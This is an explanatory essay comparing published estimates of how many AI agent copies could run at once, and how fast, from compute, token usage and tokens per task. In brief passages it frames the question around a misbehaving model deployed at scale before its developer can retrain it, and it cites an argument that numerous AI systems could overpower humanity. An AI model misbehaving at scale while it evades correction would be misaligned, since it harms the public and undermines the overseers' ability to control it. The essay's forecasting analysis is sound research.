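# How Many AI Agents Could Run at Once, and How Fast: Estimates from Compute

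## What counts as a copy, and what counts as human speed

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, and each copy can write faster than a person types. Suppose a widely used model starts to misbehave, and its developer needs several weeks to notice the fault, retrain the model and replace it. How much the copies could do in that time depends on how many of them the available chips can run, how fast each one works, and how much of the output is useful. Published estimates of these quantities differ by factors of ten or more. Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about hardware, but much of it comes from differences in what each author counts as one copy and how fast each author assumes a person works.

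Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Four tokens make roughly three English words. A model writes by calculating one new token from all the text so far, appending it, and repeating. Running a trained model this way is called inference, while training is the much larcomputation that sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An agent is a model working on a task in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to run code or search the web. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write its next command.

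The weights are a file, and a developer can load that file onto as many sets of chips as it owns or rents. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, while each running instance of the finished model needs only a few dozen. If training used 30,000 GPUs and each instance needed 30, for example, the training cluster could hold 1,000 instances. Jacob Steinhardt's forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) explains that training a model already means running many copies of it in parallel, so the developer still has the hardware to do that when training ends.

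An instance usually runs many copies at once. The chips can read the weights from memory once and apply them to a whole batch of separate sessions, each serving a different user or agent. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a fictional AI company, therefore calculates the number of copies by multiplying the number of instances by the average batch size. A copy in this sense is one continuously running agent session. It has its own task and record of the text so far, but shares weights and chips with perhaps hundreds of others.

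### Many slow copies or few fast ones

Every estimate of the number of copies, however its author gets there, comes down to one identity:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{total throughput}}{\text{speed per copy}}$$

Speed per copy is the number of tokens one session produces each second. Total throughput is the sum of these speeds across all sessions. Researchers get the total from usage records or from the chips, as in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Hardware that produces a million tokens a second can serve 20,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, or 4,000 copies at 250.

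That example holds the total number of tokens per second fixed, but in practice the total falls as the operator pushes for speed. Dean works through two extremes for 1,000 units of an inference chip that a leading company might have in 2027. With one instance per chip and as many sessions as memory allows, the hardware runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, for a total of about 20 million tokens a second. With each instance spread over ten chips and a batch of only ten sessions, it runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so the total drops to 1.35 million tokens a second, about a fifteenth as much. The total drops because the chips still have to read all the weights for every step, and a small batch produces far fewer tokens per reading.

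Steinhardt's general rule is that an operator can make a model *k*² times faster by giving up a factor of *k* in throughput. Since throughput is the number of copies times their speed, the number of copies then falls by a factor of *k*³. If *k* is 5, each copy runs 25 times faster, total throughput drops to a fifth, and one copy runs for every 125 that ran before.

Steinhardt himself misapplies the rule, as multiplying copies by speed shows. The forecast has 1.8 million copies of a 2030 model running at 5 times human speed, or a fifth as many copies, 360,000, at 125 times human speed. The first option produces as much text as 9 million people thinking nonstop, and the second as much as 45 million. Total throughput therefore rises fivefold, when under the rule it should fall fivefold. The rule allows only 14,400 copies at the higher speed.

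### Sessions, working hours and finished work

"A million AI workers" can mean a million sessions open at once, enough hours of work to fill a million full-time jobs, or as much finished work as a million people would deliver. Authors easily switch between these three quantities.

The identity gives the number of concurrent sessions. Converting that number into an equivalent number of full-time employees requires adjusting for working hours, since an agent needs no nights or weekends off. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one agent that never stops supplies the hours of 168 / 40 = 4.2 people. A hundred thousand such agents supply the hours of 420,000 full-time staff. This conversion adjusts only for hours worked, not for how much an agent gets done in an hour.

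Estimates that assume the same rate of human thought can still differ in how many hours they count as working time. In an estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, Epoch AI divides the tokens a model generates in a day by the tokens a person gets through in an eight-hour working day. A copy running at human speed around the clock therefore counts as three workers, or 4.2 if weekends are included. Steinhardt instead counts every hour of the year. The computation that trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have been enough to generate about 900 billion tokens, which Steinhardt converts at 500 tokens a minute into about 3,400 years of work. That result implies 525,600 working minutes a year, with no time for sleep. In 40-hour weeks, the same number of tokens would come to about 14,000 years. Comparing the two estimates therefore requires adjusting for this factor of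 4.2.

Finished work is the most important of the three to measure, and the hardest. By this measure, a group of agents equals the number of people who would complete the same tasks in the same time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that output by a person's daily thinking, measured in tokens, gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the tokens GPT-5 needs to finish software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Both calculations use the same hardware and token count, but their results differ by a factor of between 3 and 33.

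AI 2027 describes a workforce that could be reported as 200,000, 50,000, 1.5 million or 6.3 million, depending on what is counted. In March 2027 of the scenario, the company runs 200,000 copies of its newest model, which the text equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That is four copies per coder, but a footnote to the same sentence gives roughly eight, some of them perhaps smaller models handling subtasks, which would make only 25,000 coders. At 30 times speed, the 50,000 coders would do the work of 1.5 million at normal speed, or of 6.3 million people on a 40-hour week if the coders also worked day and night.

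### How fast does a person think?

A claim that a model runs at "20 times human speed" depends on the figure used for human speed. Epoch AI uses 380 words of thought a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, which is 8.4 tokens a second. Epoch AI chose thinking speed over speaking or writing speed because people think many more words than they say or write, so counting only the visible words would underestimate human speed.

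Steinhardt used the same figure of 380 words a minute in 2023 and attributes it to a study by Korba on the rate of inner speech. People seem to think in fragments of a few words. Korba's study gives 380 words a minute if only those words are counted, and about 4,200 if each fragment is written out as a full sentence. Steinhardt chose the lower number partly because it is close to rates that are easier to measure. Skilled readers manage 250 to 350 words a minute and speakers 120 to 200, and listeners can follow speech at two or more times its normal pace, which puts listening at around 400. The 380 figure is therefore partly a measurement of thought and partly a convention that roughly matches reading and listening speeds.

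Psychologists who study inner speech would probably be uneasy about any single number for its speed. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, a review of the field, point out that nobody can observe it directly, so researchers depend on questionnaires, random prompts during the day, and tasks that block inner speech to see which other abilities suffer. They also distinguish expanded inner speech, which resembles a conversation, from condensed inner speech, which drops most of the grammar. In the condensed form, a single word such as "interview" can stand for the appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. In Fernyhough's model the condensed form is the default, and people shift to the expanded form under stress or when a problem is hard.

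That last point matters for the comparison because expanded inner speech is slow. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) reports a study in which 20 young adults made up sentences, some aloud and some silently, and timed themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster than the spoken ones. The sample is small, and the researchers want the participants' timings checked by physical measurement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with anyone silently reciting 4,200 words a minute. Korba's higher figure must be the number of words per minute that the flashes would come to if someone spelled them out, rather than the speed of silent recitation. If Fernyhough's model is right, a programmer stuck on a difficult bug may be thinking closer to speaking pace than to 380 words a minute.

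The human speed used for AI 2027 is higher than Epoch AI's. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which makes a person's speed 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. Dean cites no research for this figure. It seems high, since it is about twice the rate of a skilled reader and 1.5 times Steinhardt's figure for listening.

The choice matters a good deal for a model that writes 230 tokens a second, which is Dean's projection for early 2027. At four tokens to three words:

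| Yardstick for a person | Words a minute | Tokens a second | 230 tokens a second is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 65 times as fast |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 35 times |
| Thought, counted in flashes | 380 | 8.4 | 27 times |
| Listening to speeded-up speech | 400 | 8.9 | 26 times |
| AI 2027's thinking speed | 600 | 13.3 | 17 times |
| Thought, written out in full | 4,200 | 93 | 2.5 times |

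Dean rounds the result to "around 20x", which is fair by Dean's own measure of human speed. By Epoch AI's measure it would be 27, and comparing the model with a person talking gives 65. Even without the last row, whose meaning is the least clear, the multiple varies almost fourfold. It also depends on the number of tokens per word. Steinhardt suspects that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word is more realistic than about 1.33, and at 2 the 27 falls to 18.

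For most purposes, 380 words a minute seems the most sensible of these, mainly because it is close to reading and listening speeds that psychologists can measure. Quoting the raw tokens per second next to any multiple takes little effort and lets a reader redo the division.

Even with a better estimate of thinking speed, a token would not always represent the same amount of human work. A model writes as it thinks, and some of what it writes, such as code or an argument with references, takes a person far longer than the word count suggests. But models are also wordy, and Steinhardt doubts that training could make their text as compact as human thought. Epoch AI gives translation as a case that favours the model, since GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply. Steinhardt advises picturing a sped-up worker with an odd set of skills rather than a sped-up human.

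Human speed can also be measured in bits of information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process only about 10 bits of relevant information a second in many kinds of tasks, including typing and memory. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* compares this rate to the pace of a conversation. The measure counts only choices that change the result, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. Bits don't convert simply into tokens, because the information in a token depends on how predictable it was. By the same standard, though, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before correcting one line of a program would get credit only for the corrected line.

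## Estimates from the compute used to train a model

The oldest way to estimate how many copies of a model could run at once is to divide the computing power, or compute, used to train it by the compute that one copy uses. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

### From training tokens to copies

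A model with *N* weights, also called parameters, takes about 2*N* FLOP to produce one token, because the chips multiply by each weight once and add up the results. Training takes three times as much compute per token. The chips run the model forward on the text, which takes 2*N* FLOP, then work backward through it to calculate how each weight should change, which takes another 4*N*. Training on a text of *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

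If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips average 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. Suppose they then generate text at that same rate of computation:

$$\text{total throughput} = \frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{copies} = \frac{3D}{\text{speed per copy} \times T}$$

The model's size doesn't affect the estimate. A larger model needs more compute for each token it generates, but training it on the same text in the same time also took proportionally more compute. The estimate therefore depends on how fast the chips processed the training text. The same chips can generate text three times as fast, because generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one.

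Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. If a training run of that size takes 100 days, the chips process 1.74 million tokens a second, and the same chips could generate 5.2 million a second once training ends. That is enough to run about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, which is slightly faster than a person thinking at 380 words a minute, or 104,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. Finishing the training in 50 days would take twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many copies.

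Lukas Finnveden derived the same result in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), with the further assumption that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling rule. This rule, named after a DeepMind model, says that training compute is used most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Larger models are therefore trained on more text, so the number of copies that can run grows with model size. The compute used to train a model with 100 trillion parameters over a year could run enough copies to generate 200 million tokens a second. For a model ten times larger, the figure would be 2 billion. Training compute grows with the square of model size under this rule, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows a model ten times the size and ten times as many copies of it.

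The formula overestimates the number of copies for several reasons. One is that it assumes chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when a model is writing as when it is being trained, and they usually do much less. In training, chips can process long passages at once because all the text already exists. A model that is writing has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Finnveden assumes that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in both cases, while Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 30% when they run a model. If chips reach 50% in training and 5% to 30% in writing, the estimate falls from 520,000 copies to between 52,000 and 310,000.

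Long sessions further reduce the number of copies that can run. The figure of 2*N* covers only the arithmetic on the weights, but for each new token the model must also process its record of everything earlier in the session, which takes more work as the record grows. Agents also read a lot of program output, web pages and other text, and each new token they read takes about as much arithmetic as one they write. An agent that reads nine new tokens for each one it writes uses ten times the compute that the formula counts, so only a tenth as many copies can run.

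Other omissions can make the estimate too low. A developer can run a model with less precise arithmetic than training needs, or train a smaller model to imitate the large one. It may also own far more chips than it used for training. The formula gives only a first guess, which could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

### The estimates of 2022 to 2024

Estimates from this method range from 300,000 to several hundred million copies. Most of the spread comes from differences in the assumed size of the training run, since some estimates are for GPT-4 and others are for a system ten or more years away.

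Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, gives the largest of these estimates. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could threaten humanity through their numbers, and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. In a footnote, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the training compute could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. If the training run took 100 days rather than a year, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

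Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which forecasts how much compute AI will need by comparing it with living things, mainly the human brain. Karnofsky set the compute needed to run each copy at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's figure instead, and changing nothing else, reduces the total to 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would raise the total, since they imply a later date and a much larger training run.

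Finnveden looked for a minimum output that would hold for any model the world could train. At the time, the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A quarter of that, running for a year, could train a model of 11 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule and afterwards generate 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. The last line of the published calculation mistakenly gives the model size as 16 trillion parameters, which would yield only 16 million tokens a second, but the 23 million figure is correct for 11 trillion.

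Finnveden pointed out that the world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thought, AI would already be doing nearly all AI research. Finnveden therefore concluded that when AI first contributes more to the field than people do, an average token will still be worth much less than a second of expert thinking. The systems will make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting up problems and generating many candidate solutions to choose from.

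Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to nearly all of it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run perhaps a million copies of it, but added that this was not a worked calculation and that the true number might be lower. Davidson expected the number to reach 100 million by the time AI could replace all the workers at an AI company.

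Davidson's calculation, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, came to 300,000 copies. It assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days and a model of 500 billion parameters, which under the Chinchilla rule means 10 trillion tokens of text. The formula above gives the same result for those inputs, 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Davidson then assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and so could run ten times as many copies, which gives 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 500 billion Davidson assumed for GPT-4 and far fewer than the 5 trillion the extrapolation implies.

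*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumes that better algorithms keep the cost per token flat as models improve. It estimates that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could run once AI can do the work of a remote employee, and that they would run at ten or more times human speed soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner equates a person with 100 tokens a minute of inner monologue, about a fifth of the rate that Epoch AI uses. At Epoch AI's rate, the estimate would be about 20 million.

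Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the estimate and ties it to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Amodei doesn't show the arithmetic, but the formula can be used to calculate how large a training run the estimate implies. One million copies at ten times Epoch AI's figure for human speed would write 84 million tokens a second. A cluster with that capacity would process about 240 trillion tokens in a 100-day training run, 16 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. At 100 times human speed, the training run would need 2,400 trillion. The lower end seems within reach if the developer also reduces the compute needed to run the model after training.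 The upper end, for a million or more copies at once, looks hard to reach on the training cluster alone.

### Dividing by a human brain

Some researchers divide the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute instead of counting tokens. The usual estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that this is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

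Epoch AI applied the method to OpenAI's hardware for running models, which it estimates can perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the hardware matches about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and calls it about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million.

The ratio of 500 is wrong, because 7 million is 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded figure of 116,000. Epoch AI also gets 80 million workers by counting tokens alone, but that is 800 times 100,000, so it doesn't explain the 500 either. The gap narrows further when workers are counted the same way in both estimates. In Epoch AI's eight-hour days, the 116,000 brains are equivalent to about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million. With Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain instead of 10¹⁵, they would be equivalent to 3.5 million workers, half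 of Epoch AI's figure.

The brain-based number is low because current models use little compute per word. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token. At the pace of human thought, 8.4 tokens a second, it would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumed for the brain. Language models may be more efficient than brains, or a token from GPT-5 may represent less thinking than the equivalent words in a person's head. The brain-based method can't show which is true, and nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s to within a factor of ten, so the method is a weak guide to how many workers a given set of chips could replace.

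### If the best work needs far more computation

All these calculations assume that each copy of a model uses a fixed amount of compute per second. Since late 2024, AI companies have also sold models that work better the longer they reason before answering, which could greatly reduce the number of copies that can run at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* (2024) that if a model first matches the best human experts only by using an enormous amount of compute on each task, its developer would be able to run very few copies at that level.

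Greenblatt illustrated this with OpenAI's spending on compute, which was about $5 billion in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, a leading company would have $15 million worth of compute an hour three years later. A top expert costs perhaps $300 an hour, so that budget would pay for 50,000 experts. If the AI costs ten times as much as the person it replaces, the budget pays for the equivalent of only 5,000. Running the AI day and night multiplies that by about four, to 20,000 human-equivalents, which is one five-thousandth of Aschenbrenner's figure.

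Epoch AI studied the trade-off between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. It found that a developer can roughly make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using ten times as much compute on each task, though only over a range of a few factors of ten. A developer in a hurry could therefore reach expert level with a training run a tenth as large. The smaller run would use a tenth as many chips, and each task would need ten times as much compute, so those chips could do only a hundredth as much work as the chips from the full-size run. The first developer to reach a given level of ability is likely to have taken this shortcut, so there could be very few of the first such systems.

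The argument is also relevant to Finnveden's prediction of many mediocre AIs. Greenblatt pointed out in a later review of that post that extra computation can produce better answers as well as more of them. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps is still mediocre thinking, even though it adds up to something better. The dispute is partly about words, but Greenblatt's point holds for counting copies. A thousand streams of text used to produce one expert-level answer should count as one worker.

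In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much computation hard tasks need. It gave agents increasing token budgets and recorded which tasks they could solve with each. In a set of narrow hacking tasks, about 8% required at least 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25%. More tokens helped little on tasks where an agent could not check its own work, such as a benchmark of health questions.

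For each of 211 software and 78 hacking tasks, the institute also took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. At a power of 1, an agent uses the same number of tokens per hour of human work however long the task is, and at 0.7 it uses fewer on longer tasks, so a 40-hour task takes only 13 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Because longer tasks don't need more tokens per hour of human work at either power, their length alone does not make AI labour scarce.

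AISI's illustration of the trend is harder to accept. In it, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Even if token use grew in proportion to task length (a power of 1), a 40-hour week would use only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. For the week to reach a billion tokens, the hour would have to use 25 million and the minute more than 400,000. The fitted power is based on 289 tasks and is probably the better guide, although individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

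Greenblatt's argument depends more on the difficulty of tasks than on their length, and the results on difficulty give it some support. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete 14-hour tasks. The budget grew 20-fold while the task length grew 7-fold, so the budget per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million.

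In the worked example, chips that write 5.2 million tokens a second could run 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. At that last rate of 3.6 million tokens per hour of human work, they would do the work of only about 5,200 people at any moment, or 22,000 full-time staff. This estimate is probably too low, because many runs succeed before they exhaust their budget, and AISI counts all the tokens an agent uses rather than only those it writes. Its closeness to Greenblatt's 20,000 is a coincidence, since the two calculations share no inputs.

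The assumption that top performance will cost ten times as much as a person looks less secure. Epoch AI lists GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens. At that rate, a 50-million-token attempt at a 14-hour task costs $500, while a software engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour would cost $700 to $1,400. In one of the most expensive cases AISI describes, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs from scratch. That would cost up to $10,000 for work that would take an engineer weeks. Newer models may charge more per token, and neither example involves research at the level of the best human experts. But in areas where agents can check their own work, even very large token budgets have so far cost about as much as human labour or less.

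### How fast the cost falls

Scarcity is also temporary, because the cost of any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Greenblatt made this point at the outset, citing GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. A year and a half after GPT-4's training, it was roughly as capable as GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper to use, which is a drop of about 20 times per year. Greenblatt acknowledged choosing a striking case, but expected later gains to be even faster once AI did much of the research. If the cost fell 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million.

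A broader measure gives a much slower rate. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of models that a given set of chips can run has risen a little more than threefold a year over five years. The stock of chips is also growing, and Greenblatt estimates that total compute increases by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, counting both higher spending and better hardware. The table shows how long a shortage would last at each rate, starting from Greenblatt's 20,000 workers at ten times human cost.

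| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until AI costs the same as a person | Time to 1 million workers on the same chips | Time to 1 million if compute also grows 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 43 months | 18 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 50 times | 7 months | 12 months | 9 months |

In the discussion under the post, Greenblatt guessed that the shortage would last three months or less. None of these rates is fast enough for that. Closing a tenfold cost gap in three months requires a pace that would improve efficiency 10,000-fold in a year. The guess depends on AI research speeding up enormously, or on the early systems being so wasteful that their developer can quickly remove the worst of the waste, for example by training a cheaper model on the expensive one's answers (distillation). Without such a jump, a shortage of nine months to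 two years fits the historical record better.

The 2026 evidence on efficiency is mixed. AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors, but do worse on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the set. They also gain more from large budgets than older models do, which gives developers a reason to use the savings on harder problems. So at any moment there are probably a great many AI workers at the level that was expensive a year or two earlier, and far fewer at the current best level. Greenblatt warned that by the time expert-level AI is abundant, its developer may also be able to run a small number of systems well beyond any human expert.

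## Estimates from tokens processed and tokens needed per task

Usage figures allow an estimate that needs no assumptions about training:

$$\text{workers} = \frac{\text{tokens produced per day}}{\text{tokens per human working day}}$$

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and estimated that the company had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

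### How many tokens OpenAI produces

Epoch AI estimated the daily total twice, once from OpenAI's chips and once from its users' messages. For the first estimate, it used press reports to put OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which 44%, or 480,000, ran finished models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 480,000 of them at full speed would perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is roughly 12% of that, within the 5% to 30% of full speed it assumes for chips running models.

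At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that much compute is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 100 trillion. If we also include the full range of chip efficiency, the total could be 7 to 250 trillion.

The calculation from messages starts with the 2.6 billion that ChatGPT users sent each day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Growth at that rate gives about 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day, and added a quarter for developers whose software uses the models through OpenAI's API, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two calculations gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, enough for 4.4 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

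The assumption of 4,000 tokens per message looks high if it covers only what the model writes. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, in which the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. At 800 tokens per reply, 4 billion messages a day would produce 3.2 trillion tokens. ChatGPT's hidden reasoning could raise the average, but it would take a fivefold increase to reach 4,000.

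Epoch AI checked its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day against Google, whose models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The check is weak because Google's count very likely includes text the models read as well as text they wrote. At the ratio Epoch AI later used for Google, eight input tokens for each output token, Google's models would have written about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. A December 2025 interview quoted in *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) gives better support. The speaker guessed that an AI company might be generating "something on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day".

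### How many tokens match a day's work

Epoch AI's figure of 80 million workers comes from dividing those 19 trillion tokens by a person's 240,000 tokens of thought a day. Its lower range, 2.4 to 24 million, instead uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed in tests by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day of such tasks.

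The published median of 7 million corresponds to 2.7 million tokens per working day, or 340,000 per hour. The median is close to 7.6 million, the geometric midpoint of the range from METR's tasks, so the much higher estimate based on thinking speed seems to have had little influence on it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of tokens per working day, which ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. The supply of tokens ranges from 10 to 100 trillion, a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent and the ranges equally reliable, tokens per working day account for about 70% of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

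Even combined, these ranges are too narrow to produce the published interval. At 19 trillion tokens a day, the low end of 400,000 workers implies 48 million tokens per working day, six times the highest figure from METR's tasks. The high end of 300 million workers implies only 63,000, a quarter of the number a person thinks in a day. Epoch AI evidently allowed for the possibility that the true number of tokens needed for a day's work lies well outside the values it had measured.

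### Counting only the work that models can do

The estimate of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already complete. Epoch AI says OpenAI could not have used the models to do 7 million people's jobs, because most jobs include work that the models fail at however many tokens they use. The number would matter more if the models could do AI research from start to finish. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff combined, so even the low end of its interval would be 40 times as many.

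The number of tokens per human-hour is undefined for work that a model can't do. METR (2026) makes this point about any measure of the resources a model needs to reach a target score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. An average over completed tasks therefore leaves out the work for which the number would be highest.

A tokens-per-task figure can also leave out failed attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Near that length, each finished task takes about two attempts, so a figure based only on successful runs would make the workforce look about twice as large as it is. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. The human times are uncertain too, because METR uses experts' estimates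 for some tasks where it has no reliable measurements.

Costs also climb as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated GPT-5's cost per hour of human work from a METR chart of its performance at different levels of spending. His estimates were about $13 for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI assumes, that is 1.3 million and 12 million tokens per human-hour. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then supply 1.8 million workers on the shorter tasks and 200,000 on the longer ones.

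Critics argue that Ord's method overestimates hourly costs. They also point out that the length of task models can complete has kept rising almost as fast when each run is limited to a thirty-second of what a person would cost. But other work by METR suggests that agents do become worse value relative to people as jobs get bigger. In August 2026 The Decoder described METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. The same chips could therefore replace a great many people on small jobs but far fewer on large ones, which a single number of workers doesn't show.

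Much of the work counted as done by AI includes some human labour, and tokens per task don't measure the time that labour takes. The investor Tom Tunguz, writing about figures from OpenAI, reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

### Two estimates for the whole world

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate how many people's work AI chips could do. In METR's software study, about $80 of model use at API prices did the equivalent of 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice as much per hour, so Milkweed concluded that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. Nvidia's chips came to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran models, they would do the work of 8 million people at any moment, just under 1% of the world's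 billion knowledge workers.

The half-hour figure depends on the rental price. At $3 an hour, $6 would buy two hours on an H100, and the total would drop to 2 million workers. The estimate also depends on the tasks. Milkweed cites a study using RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, in which an eight-hour agent run cost $123. That is $15 an hour, or 1.3 H100-hours at Amazon's price, and gives about 3 million workers, provided the agent achieved as much in eight hours as a person would.

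*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million "digital employees". It starts from 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, of which 60%, or 3.6 million, run models. A group of eight chips produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and 1,500 on average, enough for 15 agents writing 100 tokens a second each. The 3.6 million chips form 450,000 such groups, which together run 6.75 million agents.

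The published totals of 7, 8 and 6.8 million are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's total covers one company and counts eight-hour working days. The other two cover the world and count work going on at any moment, so they have to be multiplied by three to convert them to eight-hour working days.

| Estimate | Chips running models | Published total | Total in eight-hour days | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
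| Epoch AI | 480,000 (OpenAI) | 7 million | 7 million | 15 |
| Milkweed | 4 million (world) | 8 million | 24 million | 6 |
| March 2026 estimate | 3.6 million (world) | 6.8 million | 20 million | 6 |

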